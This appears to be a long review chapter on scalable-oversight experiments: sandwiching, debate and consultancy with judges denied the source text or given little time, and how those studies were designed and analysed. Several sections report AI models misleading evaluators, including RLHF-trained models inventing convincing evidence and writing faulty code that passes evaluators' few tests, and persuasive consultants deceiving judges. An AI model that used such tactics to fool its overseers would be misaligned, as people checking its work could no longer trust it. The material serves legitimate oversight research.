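A sandwiching experiment needs overseers who are worse at the task than the model, but two of the ten recruits were better. Working alone, one scored 84 per cent on MMLU and the other scored 89 per cent on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the pair suggested that one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They dropped both, so every human score in the table comes from four people.

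With these two included, the unassisted averages are

MMLU: (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 ≈ 62.6 per cent

QuALITY: (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 ≈ 56.7 per cent

The model's lead over unaided people then shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.0 on MMLU and from 18.3 to 10.2 on QuALITY, even in its best condition.

The researchers did not publish the pair's scores with the assistant, so nobody else can recalculate the gain exactly, but the main result holds under two plausible assumptions. If the assistant made no difference to the pair, the average gain would be 14.6 points on MMLU and 22.6 on QuALITY, and the recovered shares would hardly change, at 53 and 61 per cent. If it misled them so often that they fell to the level of the other four, the gains would be 12.8 and 20.1 points, and the shares 47 and 55 per cent.

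There is a good argument for leaving such people out, since nobody supervising a system better than all humans will be able to outdo it alone. But as the researchers acknowledged, the exclusion also made it harder to see cases in which the assistant didn't help or did harm. A persuasive wrong answer does the most harm to people who already know the right one. The researchers also excluded people for scoring too high on the same measure that served as the baseline, which was bound to lower the baseline. They could not have seen those scores until late in the experiment, because the unassisted questions came last. A short qualifying test on other questions would have identified both recruits at the start.

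### Confident and wrong

After each question, the program revealed the correct answer to encourage people to try more ways of questioning the assistant and learn which ones worked. Real overseers would not get this feedback and would have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues counted the feedback among the experiment's main limitations.

They checked whether the feedback had raised the scores, and found that accuracy rose by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. They also noted that people did the assisted questions first, so anything they learned should have helped them more on the unassisted ones and made the assistant look less useful. That argument applies only to learning about the subject matter. A few early corrections could also teach someone to distrust the assistant's arithmetic,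 which would not help them on the unassisted questions. People may also have been tired or bored by their second hundred questions, which would make the assistant look more useful than it was.

With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent on MMLU and from 38 to 75 per cent on QuALITY. The rise on QuALITY was an improvement, because people working alone had underestimated their accuracy. The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With the assistant, this average gap fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

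The group votes were the most worrying result. They reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, but only 81 per cent of those MMLU answers and 88 per cent of those QuALITY answers were right. An organisation would be most likely to accept these answers without a further check. The voting rule may be part of the cause, because it multiplied people's probabilities as if each person had reached an opinion independently. Two people who are each 80 per cent sure of the same option produce a joint confidence of about 98 per cent. But all four people had consulted the same assistant and could have picked up the same mistake.

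One case shows how a careful overseer could go wrong. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The overseer asked the assistant for some background, then presented two of the options as true-or-false statements, each in a new conversation. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership and added that the group with a democratic leader had been the most productive. It also rejected authoritarian leadership. The overseer chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". The assistant's last reply contained a clue, because it ranked "participative" leadership above democratic leadership and so contradicted the earlier reply. But every reply pointed away from the right answer, and the overseer had nothing else to check them against.

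This happened with an assistant that nobody had trained to deceive. Questions of this kind are also common on the web, so the format was familiar to the assistant, but the researchers expected oversight to matter most on tasks unlike those a model has practised.

### Whether the gain came from checking

People using the assistant did better than the assistant alone, and Bowman and colleagues took this as some evidence that the assistant knew more than it showed when asked directly. But overseers could get the same scores simply by answering the questions they already knew and copying the assistant on the rest.

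Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this when they reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, people averaged 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second set of data from Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. If cross-examining the assistant produced correct answers, one might expect longer conversations to do better. The evidence is only suggestive, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

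A rough calculation shows what people could score with the simple strategy. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, an unaided score of 57.2 per cent on MMLU means that they knew about 43 per cent of the answers. If they copied the assistant on the other 57 per cent, and it was as accurate on those questions as on the rest, they would score between 76 and 80 per cent, depending on which of the model's scores one uses. The same calculation for QuALITY gives between 72 and 77 per cent. The actual averages were 75.4 per cent on MMLU and 76.8 per cent on QuALITY. The assistant was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so these estimates may be too high. Even so, the averages alone can't establish that the overseers were catching its mistakes.

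The difference matters because the simple strategy stops working once the overseer has no knowledge that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues then tested people on law, surgery and an invented language, where few had any knowledge to add. Participants scored 71 per cent with an assistant's help, while the assistant alone scored 75 per cent.

Later attempts to combine people and models have had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which correctly answered 80.6 per cent of a sample of the harder QuALITY questions, compared with 51.5 per cent for individual people. Across eight sets of questions, the researchers chose between the human and AI answers according to how confident each was. This raised accuracy from 68.9 per cent for the AI alone to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong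 on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a larger gain, from 87.7 to 91.3 per cent, when people took over the cases where the AI was unsure. They saw evidence the AI had gathered but not its reasoning or verdict. Neither study repeated the 2022 experiment, but both suggest that adding a person does not reliably produce a ten-point gain.

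### A checklist for the next experiment

A researcher planning a similar experiment today could avoid most of these problems at little cost.

1. Measure the overseer alone. Use questions from the same pool as the assisted ones, and mix the two conditions in random order so that practice and fatigue affect both equally. Without this score it is easy to credit the assistant with what people could do anyway. Ten people whom Recchia and colleagues allowed only to search the web scored 73 per cent, about the same as people who also saw answers from GPT-4.
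2. Measure the model alone, on the same questions and with the best prompting available. An overseer who adds something should beat a person who copies the model's answers.
3. Measure the two together, and report the questions that the model got wrong separately.
4. Measure the expert reference instead of borrowing it. Give experts the same questions, and compare individuals with individuals or groups with groups. Have them look for mistakes in the answer key as well.
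5. Fix the rules for excluding people before collecting any results. In one study, Recchia and colleagues announced in advance that they would replace anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three questions about the instructions wrong. Neither rule depended on how well the person did on the test itself. If the design requires overseers who are weaker than the model, a qualifying test can select them.
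6. Withhold the correct answers until the end. Overseers who need to get used to the assistant can practise on a different task, which is what Bowman and colleagues planned to do next.
7. Record confidence for every answer, before and after the overseer sees the model's help. Then report how often the answers with the highest confidence were wrong, because overseers would be least likely to check those again.
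8. Give margins of error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval and testing whether the result survives other reasonable choices in the analysis. In the 2022 experiment, one such choice was whether to count the two recruits who beat the model.

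## Withholding information from the overseer

An overseer who cannot see a text or picture still reasons as well as before, so the experimenter knows exactly what is missing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used this handicap in *AI safety via debate* because the AI systems of the time were weaker than people at most tasks. No one had debaters that could reason better than the judge, so the researchers gave the debaters information the judge couldn't see.

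### Judging a digit from a few pixels

The simplest version involved no people. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, while seeing only six randomly chosen non-black pixels from each image. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. A judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2 per cent of the time.

Two programs that could see the whole image then debated before this judge, one defending the right digit and the other a wrong one. Each declared its digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. After the last pixel, the program whose digit the judge scored higher won. The programs chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and checking how the judge would respond. For every image, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits, and if any of them fooled the judge, the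 program defending it got the win.

| Pixels shown | Right with random pixels | Right after debate, liar free to switch digits | Right after debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar that was free to switch lies won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit. If it was trying to pass off a 5 as a 6 and the honest debater ruled out the 6, it could argue for an 8 instead. Holding the liar to one lie raised the judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points with six pixels and 25 with four.

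A program trying to mislead the judge chose half of the pixels, yet the judge still did much better than with random ones. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), offers the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that point convincingly to the truth than pixels that point convincingly to a lie. This holds only because the liar could choose pixels but not alter them. The rules also hampered the honest side, because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and the best reply to a false 8 may be to show a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

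In the cat-or-dog game, the human debaters could say anything but could each reveal only one pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat. The honest debater draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the animal is a dog in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater points out that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. Often neither debater needs to reveal a pixel, because the judge can accept a claim about a pixel's colour if the other debater does not reveal that pixel to disprove it.

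Honest players usually won these informal games, but OpenAI usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, because people find it hard to make up detailed lies. An AI system that could quickly invent consistent details might do better than the human liars.

The original pixel experiment compared debate only with random pixels. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later version that also included consultancy, with a judge that saw four of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, consultancy got worse as the adviser searched harder for persuasive cells. With the strongest search, the first debater in a debate named the right class 4.8 to 22.9 points more often than the adviser in a consultancy, depending on the set of images. Debate's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained judges on the debates and consultancies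 themselves and let them see which digit each side was claiming. On MNIST, these judges were right 94.4 per cent of the time after consultancy and 94.1 per cent after the best form of debate.

The opponent had mainly protected a naive judge from hand-picked evidence, and a judge that had learned how an interested party picks evidence needed less protection. The result may not apply to text, because four random cells are often enough to identify a digit, while random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it.

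### Judges who cannot see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid a story from the judge, rather than an image, and let the debaters read it. They took questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, choosing ones that most hurried readers got wrong and all unhurried readers got right. For each question, they kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge was little help with invented events, and in 91 per cent of debates the judge's opening estimate was within five points of 50–50.

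Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation from the story. A consultant got twice as much space and had the wrong answer half the time. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

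S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who continues twice and ends 80 per cent sure of the right answer scores about −0.42. One who ends 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.42. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they really believed, and lost heavily when they were confident and wrong.

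Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy averaged 11 points after debates and 17 after consultancies. Judges who were at least 95 per cent sure after a debate were still overconfident, since they were right 88 per cent of the time. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who declared 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so by this measure the average consultancy was worse than no consultation. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the difference from zero.

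The comparison has weaknesses. There were 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the two methods were equally good. The team introduced consultancy only in June, four months after data collection began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. As in Bowman's experiment, the overseers learned the correct answer after every session.

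When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and was bad at deceiving judges. They were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, deceived judges 40 per cent of the time.

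*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) produced better debates between language models. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. To keep the amount of reading equal, each debater had up to 150 words per round and a consultant had 300. The judges were either language models or 21 people, whom the researchers chose from 30 recruits for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. Selecting on accuracy would have required the correct answers, which nobody will have when supervising a superhuman system.

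| Judge, and who argued | Without help | After consultancy | After debate | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People, GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| People, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

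In the human debates of 2023, debate recovered (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80 per cent, of the gap, compared with 56 per cent for consultancy. For the model judge in the later study, the shares were about 63 per cent with debate and 13 per cent with consultancy. The share for that study's human judges is hard to determine. Debate recovered 97 per cent of the gap if readers with the story would score 89 per cent, but only 70 per cent if they would score 100. The 89 per cent comes from a broader set of questions, and Khan and colleagues kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so readers with the story would probably score above 89 per cent on them. The 60 per cent for unaided people also comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

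### More persuasive debaters

If debate is to work for stronger models, judges should become more accurate as debaters get better at persuading them. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 versions of four language models. They made the debaters argue against one another and gave each an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. The ratings depend only on whom the judge prefers, so researchers can calculate them without knowing any correct answers. Using the answer key afterwards, the researchers found that debaters were more persuasive with the right answer than with the wrong one, and that this advantage was larger for better debaters. When two copies of the same model debated, judges were more accurate if the model had a high rating. In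 consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate.

The 2023 comparison between people and GPT-4 suggested the same pattern. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, and less accurate verdicts with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Part of the harm from persuasive consultants may have come from the judge being too trusting. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in these experiments had believed its consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Always believing the consultant would give 50 per cent accuracy, close to the 54 per cent in the table. A follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better calibrated judge and trained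 the debaters to win. According to the talk, debate was still the only method in which accuracy rose significantly as the debaters improved.

These debaters were models trained to be honest, and some conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this. They left open whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

### What a verified quotation proves

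In both reading experiments, the judge could fully trust quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues checked them with a simple program that ignored punctuation and capitalization and searched the story for the same string of words. The program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to distrust the unverified ones.

Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not tell. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the model judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy. Accuracy was higher with the quotations alone than with both together, because any prose gave the side with the wrong answer more opportunity to persuade the judge. Of 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire during the study, 81 per cent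 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

A program can check that a quote appears in a source, but not that it supports the answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which describes a system called GopherCite, used a program for the first check and human raters for the second. In one debate about a story, the question was what a man called Corrigan thinks of a stranger who claims to come from another planet. One debater argued that Corrigan does not see the stranger as a hero, and quoted his remark that he "wasn't buying it", even if he could appreciate the man's cleverness. An opponent could quote the part about cleverness as a sign of admiration. A judge who can read English can weigh the two readings, and would easily settle the question if shown the whole scene.

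Most mistakes in these experiments happened because the judge never saw key evidence. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided those that did not. When the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, the judge could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position, so the problem also arises outside the laboratory.

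An opponent can supply the missing passage only if they find it. In 67 per cent of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A more capable debater should make fewer such mistakes. But in 26 per cent, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations, and a better search would not necessarily solve that.

### Two hundred tokens of a long document

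The labellers in Ziegler's proposed experiment would each have seen one snippet, which is even less context than these judges had. Ziegler passed on a plan from another researcher, William Saunders, for using the labellers to train the model. One model learns from the labellers to judge whether a snippet supports an answer. A second model reads the entire document and learns to find the snippet that the first model will rate as the best support. A third learns to pick the answer for which the second model can find the strongest snippet.

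Suppose the document is a report on a new brake, and the question is whether the brake passed its safety test. According to page 12, all 50 brakes stopped the car within the required distance. According to page 40, the engineers threw out those results because the measuring equipment was faulty. The passage on page 12 is genuine, and a labeller who sees only that passage will reasonably rate it as strong support for "yes". Training then rewards the second model for finding it and the third for answering "yes", even though nobody has lied and every labeller has done the job properly. Ziegler recognised that a snippet could mislead out of context.

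The plan also works less well when no single snippet supports the answer. If the report gives the stopping distance on page 12 and the legal limit on page 30, neither passage alone shows whether the brake is legal. The second model may not recognise that the page with the limit is relevant. Ziegler wanted such questions because those that a single snippet can answer would make oversight too easy, but he worried that the models of 2021 would struggle with them.

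The judges in Michael's human debates saw hardly more of the text. The debaters revealed an average of 3.5 per cent of a story, about 220 tokens, and the judges were right 84 per cent of the time. Here, though, two people with opposing aims chose the passages. In the brake example, an opponent could quote page 40. The amount of text an overseer sees may therefore matter less than whether someone who has read the rest has a reason to point out what is missing.

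Having an opponent in the debate does not prevent every misleading use of true evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate may lead the judge to the right verdict while also giving them an interpretation of the evidence that one side chose strategically. An experiment that records only whether the judge's verdict is right would miss this influence.

### When the hidden thing is not a text

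A supervisor of a capable AI system will sometimes lack something that can't be quoted. Any replacement for verified quotations would then depend on what is hidden.

Some kinds of work have good substitutes for the pixels and quotations, which also give the judge something a debater cannot fake. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters arguing about a computer program could run it in front of the judge, and that debaters on open scientific questions might propose experiments. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is valid.

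A model's reasoning is harder to verify. A company can store the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and a program could check quotations from it. But language models sometimes give misleading explanations of how they reached an answer, so a verified quotation would prove to the judge only that the model wrote it, not that it describes how the model reached its answer.

Knowledge a model has absorbed from training may have no source to quote. Khan and colleagues mention this as a limit of their method, and Michael and colleagues give linguistic knowledge and the trained intuition of experts as examples. A native speaker can often tell that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to name a rule it breaks. The speaker's evidence is thousands of sentences heard over a lifetime, and no short selection from them would convince someone who did not speak the language. A powerful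 model might know things about medicine or engineering in the same way, and if two such models disagreed, a judge would have no evidence beyond their assertions.

An accurate quotation doesn't help a judge who cannot understand it. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge can check that both debaters quoted all three passages accurately and still not know what most of the words mean. A judge who isn't allowed to see a QuALITY story never has this problem, because the story is written in ordinary English.

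### The gap this handicap reproduces

Hiding the source closely reproduces one of the seven handicaps a real overseer might have, which is being unable to see what the model saw or did. A manager who receives a conclusion drawn from a million documents is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the source. The judge also lacks facts, but a short passage can supply them. Missing medical knowledge is different, because a quotation from a textbook may assume years of study.

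Withholding information does not reproduce the difficulty of following long reasoning or unfamiliar concepts. It also makes the overseer unusually aware that they lack information. A blind judge knows that there is a story they have not read and that somebody may be hiding part of it. A reviewer who thinks they have seen everything has less reason to be cautious, so the judges' fairly good calibration in debates may not carry over to such a reviewer.

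Khan and colleagues found that their method stopped working when nothing was hidden from the judge. They had GPT-4 debate itself before a GPT-4 judge on ten sets of questions, including MMLU. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate than a single model answering with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve the answers of a weaker judge, Claude 2. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments. They also pointed out that a judge who can attempt the question alone can ignore the debate, while one who cannot see the story has to rely on it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later compared tasks with and without hidden information on a larger scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges who can see the whole problem and must decide whether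 a proposed answer is right.

Michael and colleagues defend hiding the story from judges because it more closely approximates judging systems that know far more than their overseer. They contrast this with earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which judges could skim the story for 90 seconds and did not benefit significantly from debate. This is a good argument for the handicap when the overseer lacks knowledge they could use, but it does not extend to overseers who have all the evidence and cannot work out what follows from it.

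The later pixel study explains that a judge with unlimited time to think but a limited view would need no arguments, because it could work out for itself what each piece of evidence implied. Arguments help a judge who cannot do this. In the reading experiments, the model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, so the help came from the choice of evidence. A debate method could do very well on such a test without making a difficult argument any easier to follow.

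## Limiting the overseer's time

A time limit gives the overseer the whole story but not enough time to read it, whereas a judge who cannot see the story can still think about the quotations for as long as they like. This handicap is cheap, and the expert reference is easy to get without recruiting specialists, because a person of the same ability can supply the right answer when there is no time limit.

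An experimenter can also tighten the limit gradually. Giving different groups one, five and twenty minutes produces a curve of accuracy against time. The experimenter can use this curve to measure the value of help in minutes, whereas expertise has no unit as convenient. If people with an assistant and five minutes do as well as people alone with fifteen, the assistant has saved them ten minutes. But none of the experiments below measured more than a short stretch of the curve.

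### Programming in ten-minute turns

In one of the earliest experiments with a strict time limit, people solved problems rather than judging answers. From September to November 2018, the research organisation Ought had people write programs in relay to solve mathematical problems. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. Ought (2018) described Relay, the web app for the experiment, as a minimal tool for trying out ways of dividing up thinking.

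The researchers wanted to know whether a hard problem can be split into parts that people can solve without knowing the whole. If it can, many short pieces of human work might add up to a judgement that no one person could reach in the time allowed. Short pieces are also practical for training AI systems, since researchers can collect many samples of work that takes a person ten minutes but hardly any of work that takes ten years.

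According to the organisers' account, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it took the player's full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The organiser thought the results showed little about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures.

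The relay limited what players could remember as well as their time. One person who returns to a problem for six ten-minute turns remembers some of the earlier turns, whereas six strangers have only the notes. The relay therefore came closer to simulating another listed limitation of real overseers, the inability to follow long reasoning. Any short limit can have this effect when a task takes a long time to understand. Ten minutes may be enough to check a paragraph carefully, but it may not be enough to understand a large program before checking it.

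### Debate for readers in a hurry

Two experiments at New York University tested whether arguments help people who have the text but little time. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first. Fourteen hired writers read QuALITY stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had a 500-character limit and came with one to three short quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers, who could all see the story, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some also got the quotations, with links to their places in the text, and some got both the quotations and the arguments.

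The workers answered most accurately with quotations and no arguments, and least accurately with the story alone. On questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, they were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with quotations added, and 71.7 per cent with both quotations and arguments added.

The two sides had written independently, so neither had pointed out the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes for each judgement. They based this limit on a pilot, in which three-quarters of the better judges' responses took no more than 101 seconds for the first arguments and 195 seconds for the story, which add up to just under five minutes. Judges could also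 abstain, which paid best if they were less than 60 per cent sure under one payment scheme and less than 75 per cent sure under the other.

| After the second round | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, 60 per cent scheme | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, 60 per cent scheme | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, 75 per cent scheme | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
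| Quotations and arguments, 75 per cent scheme | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, neither the arguments nor the second round made a significant difference to accuracy. Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated a sample of them and the average was above 7 out of 10. Some of the questions may be partly responsible. A question about a story's mood, for example, can have two defensible answers even if one is better, so a debate over it may be evenly balanced.

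Hurried readers may have needed the arguments less than judges without the story do, because the readers could click on a quotation to see the text around it. A second round of debate may also matter less than one would expect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, model judges that could not see the story were as accurate after one turn as after two.

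The 90-second timer may not have been what limited the crowdworkers' accuracy. Half of those with the story alone finished within about 69 seconds, and half of those with quotations finished within 54. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference, though they acknowledged that even 120 seconds might be too short. They paid 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a correct answer, so a worker could often earn more by moving on than by rereading. Experimenters should therefore report the time people used as well as the time limit.

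### Answers that training made more convincing

In both debate experiments, people wrote the misleading arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn to mislead hurried evaluators without being told to. They used two small language models, one to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and one to write programs for competition problems.

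Having people rate every output during training would have been too slow, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the stories, they tried two reward models, which are programs that predict human approval. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY stories, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, the researchers first observed that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training then rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

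Real people judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved of the outputs more often after training.

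| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the researchers trained the model on judgements of similar arguments, readers judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. Some of these errors may have come from counting "not sure" as a rejection. The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. In programming, its faulty code was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate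 and misled people far less.

### Whether more time would have exposed the errors

Wen's evaluators did not have enough time to read the stories. They used the full three minutes, but a QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The answer key came from readers with no time limit, so people could find the right answers if they had enough time. An evaluator who read the whole story would also notice if a quotation was invented.

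The programming results are less reassuring. The students spent an average of 558 of their 600 seconds on programs from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct. It passed only 26.8 per cent of the problem's official tests. If someone had picked four of those at random, the chance of its passing them all would have been about

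0.268⁴ ≈ 0.005

or one in 200. Four tests were enough to expose the program, but the evaluator had chosen the wrong four. With an extra hour, a student might have worked out the correct output for a more complicated case, or might have written ten more easy tests and become surer of the wrong verdict.

Wen and colleagues did not try longer time limits, so their study does not show how much of the effect came from haste. They describe their limits as "decent yet not redundant" and recommend studying evaluators of greater or lesser ability. The answer key does not show what an evaluator with more time would have decided, because the people who produced it never saw the trained model's arguments. A persuasive argument might influence even someone who then reads the whole story. Giving different groups the same outputs for three, fifteen and forty-five minutes would show how much the time limit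 mattered.

A separate dispute concerns what caused the model to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model in training received only the opening of each one, which for about 88 per cent of the training questions was not enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. They repeated one of the two story set-ups with the full text, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which had been the sign of a model exploiting its reward. They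 did not repeat the human evaluations.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team defended withholding the story from the reward model as a deliberate stand-in for limited time, arguing that a hurried person cannot check a long article for every answer. But the two handicaps are not interchangeable. Someone with three minutes can still search the story for a suspicious quotation, as Wen's evaluators could, whereas a reward model without the story cannot penalise an invented one. The human results still show that people with three minutes accept more wrong answers from a model trained in this way, but they are weaker evidence about what ordinary training on human approval would produce.

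### How haste changes the way people check

A hurried reader will usually catch up with a patient one if given more minutes, but those minutes may not help an overseer who lacks a concept. A year of study might close some other gaps, but an experimenter can't reproduce the lack of that year by taking away 20 minutes.

People in a hurry also search for keywords instead of reading, and they rely on superficial signs. Parrish and colleagues suspected that some workers were better than others at guessing which words to search for. When workers were shown arguments, each extra quotation made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and longer arguments had a small advantage. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading. Hurried overseers may also skip cross-examination,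 as in Bowman's timed reading task, where people rarely reset the assistant.

An overseer who has plenty of time but doesn't understand the subject could ask for definitions, put the same question in several ways and follow up every contradiction. A time limit makes this harder, so timed experiments will tend to undervalue methods that depend on patient questioning and favour those that give the overseer something short to agree with.

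### When overseers really are short of time

The analogy is much closer when people understand the work but have too much of it to check. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026), an opinion paper on academic peer review, argues that one author with AI can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

Software companies already have this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review) per engineer. By April 2026 the company received 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

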